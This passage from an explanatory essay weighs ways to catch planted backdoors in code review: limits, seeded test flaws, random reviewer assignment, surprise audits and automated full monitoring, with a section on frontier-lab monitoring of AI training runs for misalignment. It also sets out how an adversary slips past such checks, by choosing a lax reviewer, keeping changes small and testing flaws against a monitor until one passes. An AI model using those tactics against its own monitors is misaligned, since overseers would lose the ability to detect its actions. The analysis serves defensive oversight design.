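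Such limits are most reliable when the possible loss is easy to measure. An insurer might pay claims below $200 without review, but only up to $1,000 a year for each customer. A dishonest customer can then take at most $1,000 a year, however convincing the false claims are. The limit fails if one person can open many accounts. Limits are harder to apply to code. A backdoor does no visible damage on its first day, and a single copied password can be enough to cause serious harm, so a slow release mainly protects against accidents.

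### Checking the reviewers

All these calculations use catch rates that a real team would have to estimate. It could do this by adding harmless test flaws to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers report. If they report 32 out of 40, the best estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

Test flaws could also show whether reviewers skim small changes. The team would need about 200 test flaws in small changes and another 200 in large ones to reliably distinguish a 10% catch rate for small changes from a 20% rate for large ones. That is roughly eight a week for a year. Writing them would take a lot of work, but reviewing them would take very little if most get only a light check.

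The team has to make sure that no test flaw reaches customers, and it needs a sealed record of every test so that an author who gets caught can't claim that a real backdoor was a test. Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, especially if one person writes them all. Colleagues invent the test flaws, so a high score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a flaw that a clever adversary spent months designing. Still, regular tests with prompt feedback might keep reviewers alert, as frequent practice targets did in Wolfe and colleagues' visual-search experiments.

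Who chooses the reviewer matters too. In a second trial in Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned private pollution auditors to factories and paid them from a central pool, which made the auditors less dependent on the companies they were judging. 3ie reports that after two years these factories had lower concentrations of pollution than those under the ordinary scheme. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the audit reports also became more accurate, and the regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015.

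The trial changed the auditors' pay along with their assignment, so its results can't be attributed to random assignment alone. But software review is closely analogous, because programmers often pick who reviews their work. An adversary would pick a colleague who approves everything quickly. Assigning reviewers at random from those who know the code would remove that option without using any of the review budget, although some changes would go to people who know that part of the code less well.

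### Being hard to predict

ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, requires company auditors to include an element of unpredictability in the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. An auditor might test an account that is normally too small to check, or count the stock in a warehouse without giving notice.

The standard sets no rate for surprise checks, so an auditor could comply with a single token one. People who try to be unpredictable, instead of choosing at random, also tend to fall into habits, so a manager who has seen five years of surprise checks may guess the sixth year's. But an auditor can vary the method as well as the target. A team that always runs the same tests could occasionally run different ones, or ask a reviewer to work out what a change does before reading the author's description. This might catch a flaw designed to pass the usual check.

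The easiest measure is to ask reviewers to think like an adversary, as Bowlin did with auditors in the laboratory. Once a month, one programmer could spend an hour writing down how they would get a bad change past the team's current rule. If the answer is always to keep the change to two lines and call it a clean-up, the team can aim some of its random reviews at short changes described as clean-ups.

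### Checking everything cheaply

In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, OpenAI (2026) says that it now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, rather than a sample. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.) An adversary can't escape this monitoring by choosing a run that nobody samples, but it can still escape if the monitor fails to detect anything wrong. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in October 2026 finding gaps in OpenAI's earlier system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally.

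Reviewing every change has a large advantage over sampling a few when there is a single planted flaw. The software team's ten random deep reviews have a 0.9% chance of catching the flaw. An automated reviewer that read all 900 simple changes would do better if it caught 1% of the flaws that the existing light check misses. If it caught 20% of them, the team would have to do 225 random deep reviews a week to match it.

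The automated reviewer also has to avoid raising too many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the 900 changes, the team would have to investigate 18 false alarms a week. If each needed a deep review, they would take more time than the ten random reviews did. At 10%, the 90 false alarms would use up almost the whole review budget, and the team would need another triage rule to decide which alarms to read.

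The case for sampling is stronger against repeated attacks than this comparison suggests. An automated reviewer may miss the same kind of flaw every week, and an adversary with access to the tool can test flaws privately until one passes. A person who reads ten random changes may recognise a flaw that the tool can't, and the adversary doesn't know which ten will be read. The two methods also work well together. If the team draws its random deep reviews from changes that the automated reviewer has cleared, every flaw these reviews find is one that the tool missed, which helps the team estimate how far to trust it.
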